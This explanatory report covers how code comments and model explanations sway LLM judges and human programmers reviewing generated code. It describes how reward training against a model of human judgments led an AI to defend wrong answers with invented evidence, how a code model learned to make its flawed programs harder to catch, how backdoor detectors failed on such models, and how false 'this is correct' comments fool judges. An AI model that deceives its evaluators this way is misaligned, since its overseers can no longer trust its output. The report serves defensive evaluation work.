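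The evidence about persuasion comes from the question-answering experiment. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and its reward came from a model of human judgments. In one version, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterward. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Readers had only three minutes to check each argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and would probably have caught more errors with more time.

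In later maths experiments, Zhou found a similar pattern when a model trained on its own verdicts. Neither study shows that a code generator will learn to write misleading explanations, but both suggest it could if a judge read the explanations and rewarded the convincing ones.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal values. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did no better than chance on their own model. A detector that works on planted bad behavior may therefore fail when the behavior arises from ordinary training.

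### The useful information in comments

Honest comments can help a judge, so these experiments don't show that a judge should never see comments. Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges the same pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench in three forms. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the code alone, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 71.4% with the generator's full response, which could include an explanation outside the code.

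The difference was larger for some generators. On programs by Gemini-2.5-Pro, judging accuracy was 60.8% with the code alone, 62.1% with comments and 65.4% with the full response. An explanation of the method may help a judge follow a correct program, or may expose an error if the explanation is confused.

The strongest judges gained little or nothing from seeing comments or the full response. Gemini-2.5-Pro was right 81.4% of the time with the code alone, 82.0% with comments and 80.6% with the full response. Claude-4-Sonnet did slightly better without comments (79.3%) than with them (78.0%). Smaller judges tended to benefit more, possibly because they have more trouble following code unaided.

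These results don't contradict the finding that comments make judges too lenient, because a pairwise test can miss a change in leniency. The comments were also a normal part of each answer and weren't written to mislead.

Comments may be much more useful in real software, which often lacks a full specification. If a comment is the only record of an invariant, removing it could keep the judge from seeing that the code breaks the invariant.

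### How comments affect programmers

People don't necessarily use comments well either. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. The programmers saw short functions that they could assume were correct. For each function, they had to decide whether a model-written assertion, a line of code that checks the function's result, was right. In some cases they also saw a comment explaining the assertion.

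The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. In the most extreme example, 92% recognized the correct assertion for a function, but only 10% noticed that the incorrect one was wrong. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

Comments did not significantly improve programmers' accuracy, even when the comments described the assertion exactly. Incomplete comments, which left out part of what the assertion required, seemed to do the most harm. Programmers who saw them were right 54.3% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw exact comments. They were also more confident than programmers who saw no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

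An incomplete comment can mislead even if everything in it is true. Suppose an assertion requires a leap-year function to return true exactly when the year is divisible by 4. A comment might say that the assertion checks that leap years are divisible by 4. Leap years are divisible by 4, and the assertion does check this, but the comment omits the assertion's faulty requirement that every year divisible by 4 be a leap year. A programmer who compares the comment with the calendar rule may see nothing wrong.

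The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from comments. Its roughly 720 usable responses were divided among five conditions, so a difference of several percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Programmers who saw no comment were right 62.7% of the time, and even the 8-point gap between them and those who saw incomplete comments may be due to chance.

It also doesn't show that people resist misleading text better than models do. The comments explained assertions about code, but none contained a simple declaration that an assertion was correct, the kind of cue that most often got wrong code past the models.

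### Which defenses work

The simplest defense is to tell the judge to ignore comments. Lam and colleagues tried this with three models on the LeetCode programs, and it made almost no difference when the models answered immediately. The table shows the results with step-by-step reasoning for comments that falsely describe the code.

| Model | Accuracy without false comments | With false comments | With false comments and an instruction to ignore them |
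|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

Instructing the models to ignore the comments, which they could still see, recovered about half of DeepSeek-V3's loss but much less of the other models' losses.

Moon and colleagues asked Gemini-2.0-Flash to write test cases before judging Python programs. When a comment declared the code correct, the judge accepted 37.0% of wrong programs, down from 48.2% under the usual instructions, but rejected 28.1% of correct programs, up from 11.9%. When there was no misleading text, writing tests lowered its average accuracy from 71.6% to 66.8%. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from making the judge stricter. The comment still raised the false acceptance rate by about 7 points when the judge wrote tests, compared with about 12 under the usual instructions.

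Zhao and colleagues recommend running a comparison in both orders, which reduces the effect of position. This does much less to reduce the effect of a comment inside a program, because the comment moves with the program when the order is switched.

Removing comments before the judge sees the code is more reliable, since a comment can't mislead a judge that never reads it. An ordinary program can do this. Results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that judges do about one percentage point worse on average on contest problems without comments, but the loss could be much larger in projects whose comments record invariants. Removing comments also leaves misleading names, printed messages and unused code in place.

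For those projects, a developer could have the judge review the code twice, once with comments and once without, and send the program to a person if the verdicts differ. If the verdict changes from "wrong" to "correct" when the comments are present, that would show that the judge's approval depends on them. This doubles the number of reviews, and some verdicts will change by chance. The developer could estimate how many by repeating the review without changing anything.

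Running the code protects against false comments and explanations more directly, because they can't change what a function returns. But the reviewer still has to try an input that exposes the bug. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run every program, and the model's training still made its wrong programs harder for them to catch.
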